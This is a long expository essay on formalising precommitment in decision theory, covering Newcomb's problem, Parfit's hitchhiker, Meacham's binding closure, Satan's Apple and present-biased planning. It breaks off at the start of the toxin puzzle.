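# Formalising precommitment in decision theory

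## What precommitment is and why a theory of correct decisions needs it

To precommit is to settle in advance what one will do later. People precommit by signing contracts, handing their savings to a trustee, giving their word, or just making up their minds. Some of these methods involve a *binding act*, an available act that irrevocably fixes some or all of the agent's later choices. Others depend on the agent still being willing to carry out the plan when the time comes.

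Decision theory, a field shared by philosophers, economists and computer scientists, studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Precommitment poses a problem for its two best-known theories. In some situations, a follower of either theory would pay to bind herself to an act, yet would refuse to perform the same act later if nothing bound her. Anyone defining a correct decision must explain how both pieces of advice can be right, or which of them is wrong.

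### Decision problems and two ways of solving them

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, her utilities (how much she values each possible outcome) and her credences (her degrees of belief about what she does not know). The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if she performs the act. A lottery ticket that wins $100 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 30, if one dollar counts as one unit of utility, as it does in all the examples here. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act for every situation or observation the agent might encounter. A motorist who may see a red or green light and can stop or go has four possible policies, including "stop on red, go on green".

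The words "if she performs the act" are ambiguous, because an act can be evidence about things that it does not cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out the two standard readings side by side. They suppose that the world contains a hidden state *s*, unknown to the agent, which may influence both her act *a* and the outcome *e*. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. With *u* for utility, the agent maximises

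$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid a)\,u(e), \quad \text{where} \quad P(e \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e), \quad \text{where} \quad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

The notation do(*a*), from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, means setting the act from outside and ignoring whatever normally influences it. The two formulas differ only in their last factor. A follower of EDT revises her opinion of the hidden state based on the act she is considering, while a follower of CDT holds that opinion fixed. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) draws the same contrast in words, defining CDT by what an agent can expect to bring about by her action and EDT by the evidence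 that her action provides.

The standard case in which the theories recommend different choices is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. It involves a *predictor*, an agent or process whose earlier behaviour depends on a forecast of what the decision-maker will do. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, whose past forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time, has put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take box B alone. She has since left. The agent may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

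An agent who follows EDT takes one box because it has the higher expected value given her choice. Conditional on one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. She has some credence *q* that box B is already full, and nothing she does now can change what is inside. One-boxing is therefore worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

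With these sums, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, far below 99%. Everitt and colleagues similarly remark that the predictor hardly has to beat chance when the stakes are high enough. Their everyday examples of predictors are employers who judge whether an applicant is trustworthy and spouses who judge whether a partner is faithful. Philosophers disagree about the right answer. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

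The smoking lesion problem is a reason to doubt that EDT is the better theory. In this problem, an imaginary arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A follower of plain EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes, and most people think the CDT follower is right. Some refined versions of EDT also recommend smoking here, but they recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well.

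Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered a contract that forces her to one-box, before the predictor makes her forecast. She signs, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so to fill the box. If she is instead offered a contract that forbids her to smoke, taking effect before any cancer spreads, she declines, because it would cost her $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer. Her willingness to commit therefore reflects a real difference between the cases, which is that the predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent is going to do and the lesion's does not.

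### Why agents commit

Two economists brought precommitment into modern theory at almost the same time, for different purposes. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) studies people whose preferences change. It describes a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further off, so the weight she gives to a particular date changes as that date approaches. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives weight 1 to pleasures now, 0.7 to pleasures a year away and 0.65 to pleasures two years away, and that she can have 100 units next year or 120 the year after. Today she prefers the 120 units, by 78 to 70. A year from now the 100 units will be immediate, and she will prefer them by 100 to 84.

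Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps re-examining her plan will keep confirming it only if the weight she gives future utility falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so that λ(*t*) = *k*^*t* for some constant *k*. With any other pattern of discounting, she has two remedies. She can precommit, by removing later options or arranging a penalty for her later self, or she can plan "consistently", by choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz said he used the first remedy himself, taking his academic salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest on the difference. Economists still use this framework. Shefrin (2025) applies the term "dynamic inconsistency" both to procrastinators and to people who plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

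In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains commitment without assuming that preferences change. His agents commit because other people will respond to the commitment. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Before the bet, buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off than not buying, so the seller could have held out for that price. After the bet, it would leave him $4,000 worse off, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet helps the buyer only if the seller can see it. Otherwise, he has given up flexibility for nothing.

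Threats and promises can both give someone a reason to bind themselves to an act they would not otherwise choose. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents has no wish to call one, before or after the employer refuses, but it has a reason to bind itself to call one, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, since nobody lends to a borrower who cannot be held to the debt. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traced the idea to graduate school, where he read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book. He then found cases during five years of foreign-aid and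 military negotiations.

Schelling's seller reacts to a bet that he can inspect. People may also react to a mere forecast of what an agent will choose, which gives her a reason to settle her choice before they form the forecast, even if she has no contract to show them. Economic policy is an example. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* considers a government with a fixed, agreed objective and full knowledge of the size and timing of its policies' effects. If it always picks the best decision given the current situation, it will still fail to maximise that objective, because it is playing against rational agents and not against nature. Newcomb's problem isolates this third reason to precommit, because the predictor sees no promise, bet or statute and has only her forecast to go on.

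The three reasons call for different treatment. Strotz's consumer has different utilities at different times, but she would agree with her later self if she discounted the future at a constant rate. The government and the agent in Newcomb's problem want the same thing throughout, so more stable preferences would not help them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, but they agree in another case, which suggests that the difficulty is not only a fault of CDT. The case descends from one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this, but she is good at telling whether people mean what they say. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes both parties purely selfish. This is useful because gratitude,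 or the wrongness of breaking her word, would otherwise give the agent reasons to pay that have nothing to do with prediction.

Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 and death nothing, and the driver predicts correctly with probability *p* for either kind of agent. An agent who would pay gets a lift with probability *p* and then pays $1,000, so she expects *p* × $999,000. An agent who would not pay gets a lift only if the driver predicts wrongly, so she expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. The two are equal when *p* = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025, and above that it is better to be an agent who would pay.

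| Driver's accuracy *p* | Expected value for a payer | Expected value for a non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.51 | $509,490 | $490,000 |
| 0.70 | $699,300 | $300,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 1.00 | $999,000 | $0 |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) analyses the case with a driver who detects a refuser 70% of the time. It counts death as a loss of $1,000,000, whereas the table counts rescue as a gain of that amount. Its value for refusing is therefore −$700,000, which is $1,000,000 lower than the table's $300,000.

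Suppose the agent can bind herself while still in the desert, say by irrevocably instructing her bank to pay the driver, and that *p* is 0.99. A follower of CDT reasons that giving the instruction will cause the driver to expect payment, for an expected value of $989,010. She also knows that without it she would refuse to pay in town, for an expected value of $10,000. A follower of EDT gets the same two figures by conditioning on each act. Both give the instruction, and either would sacrifice anything worth less than $979,010 to be able to.

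Without the instruction, an agent who follows CDT or EDT would refuse to pay if the driver misread her and brought her to town anyway. Under CDT, her choice cannot put her back in the desert, and paying costs $1,000, so she compares $999,000 with $1,000,000 and keeps the money. Under EDT, she makes the same comparison, because she already knows she is in town and paying would give her no further evidence about whether the driver rescued her. In the desert, either agent can foresee that she would refuse, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her there 99 times in 100.

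EDT did well in Newcomb's problem only because the agent could not see into box B. In a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Once the agent sees the million, leaving the thousand gives her no further evidence that the million is there, so followers of EDT and CDT both take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Some philosophers still feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these intuitions differ because the desert is vivid, or because refusing to pay the driver means betraying a rescuer.

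Better planning does not remove the need for precommitment. Everitt and colleagues attribute changes of mind to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts her own later acts. They avoid these changes in part by working out values recursively, so that a plan contains only acts the agent will go on to choose. This is close in spirit to Strotz's consistent planning. A hitchhiker who plans this way correctly predicts that she will refuse to pay once rescued, but she still dies because the driver predicts the refusal too and leaves her behind.

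### One question or two

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that saying what a good decision is requires precisely defining a process that takes a problem description and identifies the best available decision relative to some set of preferences. Nobody could run such a process, but being able to write it down would show that one understood the problem. They doubt that people who cannot say what the best decision is in theory are ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice.

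When CDT or EDT serves as that process in the hitchhiker problem, it outputs binding oneself to pay if given the problem as it stands in the desert, but keeping the money if given the problem as it stands in town. The agent's aims are the same both times, and she has learned nothing on the way that her plan didn't allow for, since the plan was about what to do on reaching town. The process therefore gives conflicting evaluations of the same act in the same foreseen situation, so it seems not to have a settled meaning of "best".

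Soares and Fallenstein make the point with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. At time 1 the agent, a computer program, may rewrite her own decision procedure. At time 2 someone copies her, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play each other. At time 1 a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites herself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance, then at time 3 she regards the other copy as causally separate. Whatever her credence *r* that it will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2*r* and defecting 2*r* + 1, so she doesn't rewrite herself, and she defects. Her preferences are the same at both times, but at time 3 she no longer counts the other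 copy's move as an effect of her choice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not by itself determine the best act, because the agent also needs a method for working out what would happen if she acted differently. CDT's method gives different results depending on when she applies it, and a follower of CDT would give up some utility to prevent that change.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that commitments take foresight and sometimes money, and that one would expect a correct theory to endorse its own continued use. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), such behaviour requires the agent to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and to stop conditioning on what she has observed. Theories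 that do both are called *updateless*. An agent following one picks the policy that was best before the evidence came in and keeps to it afterwards.

Another reading of the same facts is that nothing has gone wrong, because the hitchhiker faces different decision problems in the desert and in town. In the desert she chooses whether to bind herself, and the driver has not yet decided what to do, whereas in town she chooses whether to pay after the driver has already decided. She does not contradict herself by choosing differently in different problems. Strotz took this view of his consumer, for whom it is rational today both to abandon yesterday's plan and to restrict tomorrow's choices. Two-boxers usually think the same of Newcomb's problem. Chris_Leong's *Pre-Commitment* describes their position as being that one could have had the million by committing before the prediction, but that afterwards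 it is too late. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Burgess and Joyce openly accept that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

This reply succeeds logically. The hitchhiker's answers in the desert and in town differ without contradicting each other, and anyone who thinks the difference is a defect needs a further premise, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares supply. But the reply is harder to defend in the hitchhiker's case than in that of Strotz's consumer. Strotz could say that a man with a new discount function is a different person today, and that two people with different aims may both be right. The hitchhiker's aims stay the same, so her two answers can both be correct only if a choice should be judged solely by what it can still bring about, which is the point in dispute. On that view, an agent who has no way to bind herself and answers every question correctly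 as it arises will usually die in the desert, though whether such losses count against a theory is itself contested. The opposite view also has a drawback, because the agent gives away $1,000 at a cash machine when she is already safe and knows that the money will gain her nothing from then on.

Both sides need a theory of commitment. Those who see two questions must still answer the one about the desert, so they have to say which acts bind the agent and how the driver will interpret them. Those who see a single question must explain how a plan made in the desert can govern what the agent does in town, when the planned act no longer looks best.

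A formal account would also have to specify details that the hitchhiker story leaves out. An instruction to a bank is one more option on the agent's list, whereas a firm intention to pay is a fact about how she will choose later, and one definition may not cover both. Chris_Leong distinguishes "formal" precommitment, such as a public declaration, a deposit or a change to one's own source code, from "effective" precommitment, the sense in which any agent in a deterministic world is already committed to whatever she will do. The number *p* does not specify how the driver learns of the commitment. The driver might inspect the instruction, read the agent's face or retrace her reasoning, and the difference matters to a follower of CDT, who can count only what the commitment causes in its favour. The account would also have to specify whether the agent assesses her commitment from the roadside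 or from some time before she knew that she would ever be stranded.

Real agents also cannot think through every situation to which a commitment will apply. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explained why people do not bind themselves more often and why they will pay to keep their options open. The driver, moreover, had made no commitments of her own, and when both sides commit, they can fail to reach a deal. If Schelling's buyer has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, the house goes unsold even though the buyer values it at $20,000.

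## Modelling a commitment as an extra option

One way to represent precommitment is to add acts to the agent's options without changing CDT or EDT. Either theory then applies to the hitchhiker's instruction to her bank as it does to any other act. Meacham (2010) makes this idea precise in *Binding and Its Consequences* and distinguishes it from binding as willpower, where the agent has no extra acts and simply carries out her plans.

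### The binding closure

Meacham represents a decision problem as a triple of the agent's current credences, her utilities and the set *A* of acts open to her. A *comprehensive strategy* is a kind of policy that maps every possible decision problem, including those the agent will never face, to an act in that problem's set *A*. So if an agent has the same credences, utilities and available acts on two occasions, every comprehensive strategy assigns her the same act on both.

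A *decision tree* links such problems together. Arrows branch out from a starting point, the root, and never rejoin. Each branching point, or node, represents a decision problem, and each act in that problem corresponds to one arrow leading from the node to another problem or a final outcome.

The *binding closure* of a tree is the same tree with new acts added at every node, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act takes the agent directly to the outcome she would have reached by following that strategy from that node onwards. On Meacham's definition, an agent can bind herself if and only if the tree she is in is the binding closure of some tree. He adds that the outcome of the new act and the outcome of following the strategy need to match only in the respects that matter, since making one choice instead of ten is already a small difference.

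Most real commitments settle only some of a person's future choices. Meacham allows for this with *partial strategies*, which give an act for some decision problems and nothing for the rest. The matching "partially binding" act leads to a copy of the original tree without the branches that conflict with the partial strategy. The motorist who may see a red or a green light has four comprehensive strategies for the lights. She has nine partial ones, because she can fix "stop", fix "go" or fix nothing for each colour. The nine include the four comprehensive strategies, four that settle one colour, and one that settles neither.

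Meacham's nearest case to the hitchhiker, which he does not discuss, is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that case, a follower of EDT who can bind herself before seeing the boxes will bind herself to take only one. The hitchhiker's tree works the same way. The diagram below adds the driver's response, which Meacham's trees would include in the outcomes, and assumes that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time.

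```
BEFORE CLOSURE

Desert: ask for a lift
 |-- driver leaves her                             $0
 |-- driver takes her to town
      |-- pay                                $999,000
      |-- keep the money                   $1,000,000

AFTER CLOSURE

Desert
 |-- ask for a lift, unbound            (as above)
 |-- bind herself to pay, then ask
 |    |-- driver leaves her     (0.01)             $0
 |    |-- driver takes her      (0.99)       $999,000
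 |-- bind herself to keep the money, then ask
      |-- driver leaves her     (0.99)             $0
      |-- driver takes her      (0.01)     $1,000,000
```

There are infinitely many comprehensive strategies, but here they differ only in what they prescribe in town, so two binding acts can represent them all. As before, CDT and EDT both recommend binding herself to pay, which is worth $989,010, compared with $10,000 for asking unbound. The closure also adds binding acts in town, but these come too late to help, since binding herself to pay there leaves her with $999,000 instead of $1,000,000.

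The 0.99 beside "driver takes her" comes from the definition of a binding act. By stipulation, such an act leads to whatever following the strategy would have led to, including the driver's favourable response. The construction does not specify how the driver finds out about the act.

### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne devised a case in which binding helps an agent whose values never change and whom nobody is trying to predict. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she accepts infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces have sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each gives Eve utility equal to its size. Leaving the Garden has a utility of −10. The offers come faster and faster, and all of them are made within two minutes.

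Suppose Eve is sure that her decision about one piece has no effect on her other decisions and gives her no evidence about them. Accepting the first piece gains her 1/2 and makes no difference to whether she stays in the Garden, because she will be expelled anyway if she accepts infinitely many other pieces and will stay if she accepts only finitely many. She therefore accepts it. The same reasoning applies to the *n*th piece, with a gain of 1/2^*n*, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece.

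If Eve can bind herself to accept the first *k* pieces and no more, she gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{2^{k}} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2^{k}},$$

which is 0.5 for one piece and about 0.999 for ten. No choice of *k* is best, because *k* + 1 is always slightly better. Meacham therefore lets a theory permit any act whose expected utility is close enough to the upper limit, which here is 1. If "close enough" means within a millionth, twenty pieces will do. A partial strategy works equally well: Eve can bind herself to refuse every piece after the twentieth and leave the first twenty open, since she will accept those anyway.

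Binding saves Eve only if she does it, and Meacham points out that the theories permit her to bind herself without requiring it. She could still fail by putting it off. If she expects to bind herself at the next offer, she loses nothing by accepting the present piece unbound. This is true at every offer, and if she puts it off every time, she accepts every piece. Making binding compulsory requires further assumptions about what Eve expects to do later.

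Arntzenius and colleagues compare the case with a version in which Eve chooses her whole set of pieces at once. Accepting any given piece is still better than refusing it, whatever she does about the others, but it doesn't follow that she should accept them all, because accepting any finite set is better. With finitely many options the inference would be sound, since one option would have the highest utility and it would have to include every such improvement. Binding helps Eve because it puts her in much the same position as if she chose all at once.

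The binding has to be extremely reliable, though, and the way it can fail matters most. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the whole arrangement collapses at the start and Eve accepts everything, binding herself to twenty pieces is still worth about 0.90. Now suppose that the arrangement never collapses as a whole, but at each later offer there is an independent one in ten million chance that she accepts the piece anyway. Over infinitely many offers she will, with probability 1, accept infinitely many further pieces and end with about −9. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

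### Deleting options and restricting actions

Computer scientists and economists usually model a commitment as removing options. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study a planner who moves through a graph from a start to a goal, collecting a reward on each edge she takes. She is biased towards the present, so at every node she multiplies the reward on the next edge by a number *b* greater than 1. Like Strotz's consistent planner, she knows that she will do the same at later nodes and plans accordingly.

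Their main example is a chain of nodes. At each node the planner can either move on and receive nothing or leave for the goal with a reward, which grows by a factor slightly below *b* from one node to the next. Suppose *b* is 2 and the rewards are 1, 1.90, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03. At the fourth node, leaving with 6.86 feels like 13.72, which beats the 13.03 available one step later, so she would leave. At the third node she foresees this, so she would leave there too, because leaving immediately feels like 7.22 and waiting would get her only 6.86. By the same reasoning she would leave at the second node and at the first, so she leaves at the start with 1. If somebody deletes her option to leave at the fourth node, she can only go on from there to 13.03. That beats the 2, 3.80 and 7.22 that leaving feels like at the first three nodes, so she waits at every node and collects 13.03.

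Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such deletions can guarantee the planner a fraction of the highest reward available in the original graph. If a graph without loops has *n* nodes and |*E*| edges, and *n* is greater than *b*, then for any *k* greater than 2, deleting at most 2|*E*|/*k* edges can ensure that she collects at least 1/*n*^*k* of that reward. They delete edges that are not on the best path and whose rewards lie in a chosen middle band. The remaining temptations are either large enough to be worth having or so small that, even multiplied by *b*, they will not draw her away from a much better path.

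The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. With 100 nodes and *k* = 4, up to half of the edges may be deleted, and the planner is guaranteed only one part in a hundred million of the best reward. But in a chain of 100 nodes with the growth rate above, the unaided planner gets about one part in 2 × 10^27. Adding edges gives a better guarantee. With "bypasses", which are edges with no reward that jump to a later node, the planner can collect at least 1/(*bn*) of the best reward, or 1/200 here. Bypasses resemble Meacham's binding acts, which also let the agent jump ahead in the tree. Deletion has the advantage of matching familiar devices, such as a deadline that removes the option of doing a task later.

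Meacham's partially binding acts also remove branches, but there the agent chooses to remove them at a node in the tree, using the same theory that she uses for every other choice. In the graphs, the branches are deleted before the planner sets off, and the deletion's success is measured by her total reward without the bias. She might not have agreed to it. If she could have 1 now or 1.90 a step later, deleting the immediate reward would increase her total, but she would refuse because at the start she values the 1 at 2.

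*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies two-stage games in which each player first commits to a subset of her strategies and then plays using only those strategies. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) illustrates this with a small game. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

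Row does better with *b* whatever Column does, and Column wants to match Row. Without commitment, they both play *b* and each get 1. If Row gives up *b* in the first stage, Column plays *a* and they each get 2. Row gains from deleting her better action because Column responds to the deletion.

Meacham's closure always leaves the agent free not to bind herself. Without that freedom, a power to commit can do harm. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) show this in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* with two firms choosing how much to produce. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². If they choose simultaneously, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. If one firm, the leader, can commit to an exact quantity, it chooses 1, the rival produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.4.

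Now suppose the leader must commit either to quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or to all the other quantities up to 5/3. If it chooses the first set, it will produce 1/3 and earn about 0.081. If it chooses the second, the earlier equilibrium at 5/11 is still possible, but so is one in which it produces 1/8 and earns about 0.024. There the rival expects a low quantity and produces about 0.73. The leader's best reply would be about 0.23, but it has given up that quantity, and 1/8 is the best one left. A leader that expects this equilibrium will choose the first set and earn 0.081, less than it would have earned with no power to commit. Bizzotto and colleagues note that a leader that may also decline to commit can always secure at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous choice.

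### Cost, failure and visibility

All of these models simplify the act of committing. The table lists their standard assumptions. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) explicitly states the assumptions for games.

| Model | Cost of committing | Chance of failure | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding closure (Meacham) | None, because the outcome must match the strategy's | None | Unspecified; any response by others is part of the outcome |
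| Edge deletion (Kleinberg and colleagues) | None | None | Nobody else is involved |
| Restricted actions (Bade and colleagues) | None, because payoffs depend only on later actions | None | Every player, before play begins |

Costs are the easiest of these to add back. With costs, the closure would subtract a fee from the outcome of each binding act, and some binding acts would no longer be worth choosing. Kleinberg and colleagues consider one device in which the planner pays at the start to increase later rewards. Because she is biased towards the present, the payment feels *b* times as large as it is, and in some graphs the device still leaves her with an exponentially small share of the best reward.

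A chance of failure is harder to add, because its effect depends on what others know. Suppose the bank loses one instruction in ten, and the hitchhiker then keeps the money. If the driver responds only to the instruction, the hitchhiker expects 0.99 × $999,100, or $989,109, which is $99 more than with a reliable bank. If the driver can also foresee the bank's mistakes with 99% accuracy, the hitchhiker expects 0.9 × $989,010 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $891,109. Bade and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that going back on a commitment is physically impossible or would carry too large a penalty to consider. This assumption suits their example of a general who burns a bridge behind his troops better than their example of a candidate who promises not to raise taxes beyond some limit. Bizzotto and colleagues cite other models in which agents can revise their choices at fixed times, at random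 times or by paying.

The assumption that everyone sees the commitment matters even when the agent does her own part perfectly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second player observes. This can happen in Ishii's game. Suppose Row must settle on *a* or *b* in advance, Column sees a report of Row's choice that is occasionally wrong, and neither player randomises. If Column is confident that Row has settled on *a*, she will treat any report of *b* as an error and play *a* regardless. Row can then settle on *b* and get 3. So Column cannot reasonably be confident that Row has settled on *a*, and both end up playing *b*.

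### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues accept CDT and do not think Eve's exile counts against it. In their view, she is rational throughout and suffers only because she cannot bind herself. Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Their paper does not state the rule explicitly, but they confirmed to Meacham in correspondence that it captures their position.

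Elga pointed out that the rule needs a restriction. Otherwise it would excuse a theory on which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot. Meacham suggests applying the rule only to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current credences, her utilities and the available acts.

To support their verdict on Eve, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and is certain that her own decision won't influence the others. Whatever the others do, Eve is better off with piece 37, so the adviser accepts it. All the advisers do the same, and Eve has to leave the Garden although none of them has made a mistake. An adviser who followed EDT and thought the others were like her might refuse, because her refusal would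 be evidence that they would refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reasoning.

They also reject the suggestion that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series is irrational. People face particular decisions at particular times, and a rule about whole series would give them no motive at any of those times. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces would not help Eve either, because accepting the next piece would still have the higher expected utility when it arrived.

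The principle would excuse standard theories in finite cases too. One is Reed Richter's variant of Death in Damascus. In the original case, a man knows that Death has reliably predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will meet him there. Under CDT, any reason to think that he will go to one city is a reason to go to the other. Richter places him halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He chooses his direction step by step. As he nears one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back, so he spends four extra hours in the desert, tired and thirsty. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk to it.

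The principle does not cover every case. If the forecast in Newcomb's problem is made before the agent is born, a follower of CDT will take both boxes even if she can bind herself, because binding herself cannot causally affect the forecast. This gives evidential decision theorists an advantage in the argument from riches, the charge that followers of CDT predictably end up poorer.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. A *mixed act* is a decision to let a chance device choose between ordinary acts, such as tossing a coin to decide between Damascus and Aleppo. If Death cannot predict the coin, tossing it gives the man a 50% chance of survival, and CDT no longer makes him keep switching between the two cities. One could therefore claim that unwelcome results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents without mixed acts. Meacham finds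 this implausible because the man with the coin is in a different situation, with more options and a far better chance of living. Good advice in that situation does not improve the theory's advice in the original case. He remarks that omniscience would also be useful, but nobody would ignore a theory's bad advice to people who lack it. He thinks the Binding Principle has the same flaw, since the binding closure of a tree is a different tree.

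A defender might reply that binding is a smaller change than adding a coin. The coin gives the man a chance of survival that neither city offered, whereas a binding act leads only to outcomes that the agent could have reached by her ordinary acts. But this difference favours Meacham, because Eve can refuse every piece after the twentieth without binding herself, and the hitchhiker can hand over the money in town. They don't because the theory they follow advises against it, so it is hard to blame the result on a lack of options.

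Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This would be enough to defend CDT if every theory led Eve to disaster, but some do not. His own proposal, on which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, at least permits Eve to stop. The plan-based theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to. Each of these theories has the drawback of allowing or requiring Eve to refuse a piece that would make her better off whatever she did afterwards. Meacham grants that standard decision theory may still be the best theory overall, and claims only that cases like Eve's count against it.

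The Binding Principle also raises a problem for a well-known argument about preferences. Someone who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what she started with, minus the payments. Many philosophers take this "money pump" to show that such preferences are irrational. Eve's preferences are not circular, but she too loses through a series of choices that each look like an improvement. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, examine whether binding, or a model of how an agent's beliefs shift as she deliberates, can solve cases like hers. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. Relying on the Binding Principle would not obviously save those arguments. A person with circular preferences could also avoid her losses by binding herself to refuse the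 swaps, so anyone who uses the principle to excuse CDT must explain why it does not equally excuse a theory that permits circular preferences.

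## Modelling a commitment as a plan the agent carries out unforced

Eve and the hitchhiker would need no binding act if each kept to a plan made beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can keep to a plan when breaking it would leave her better off, and many of them debate the question using a puzzle whose rules forbid binding acts.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that she fully trusts will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will reach her account by 10 a.m., hours before she is due to drink, and she may keep it even if she then changes her mind. The contract rules out outside help, so she may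 not arrange a penalty for failing to drink, hire a hypnotist or make herself forget the facts.

Suppose, for illustration, that a day of illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends at midnight to drink** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Does not intend to** | −$10,000 | $0 |

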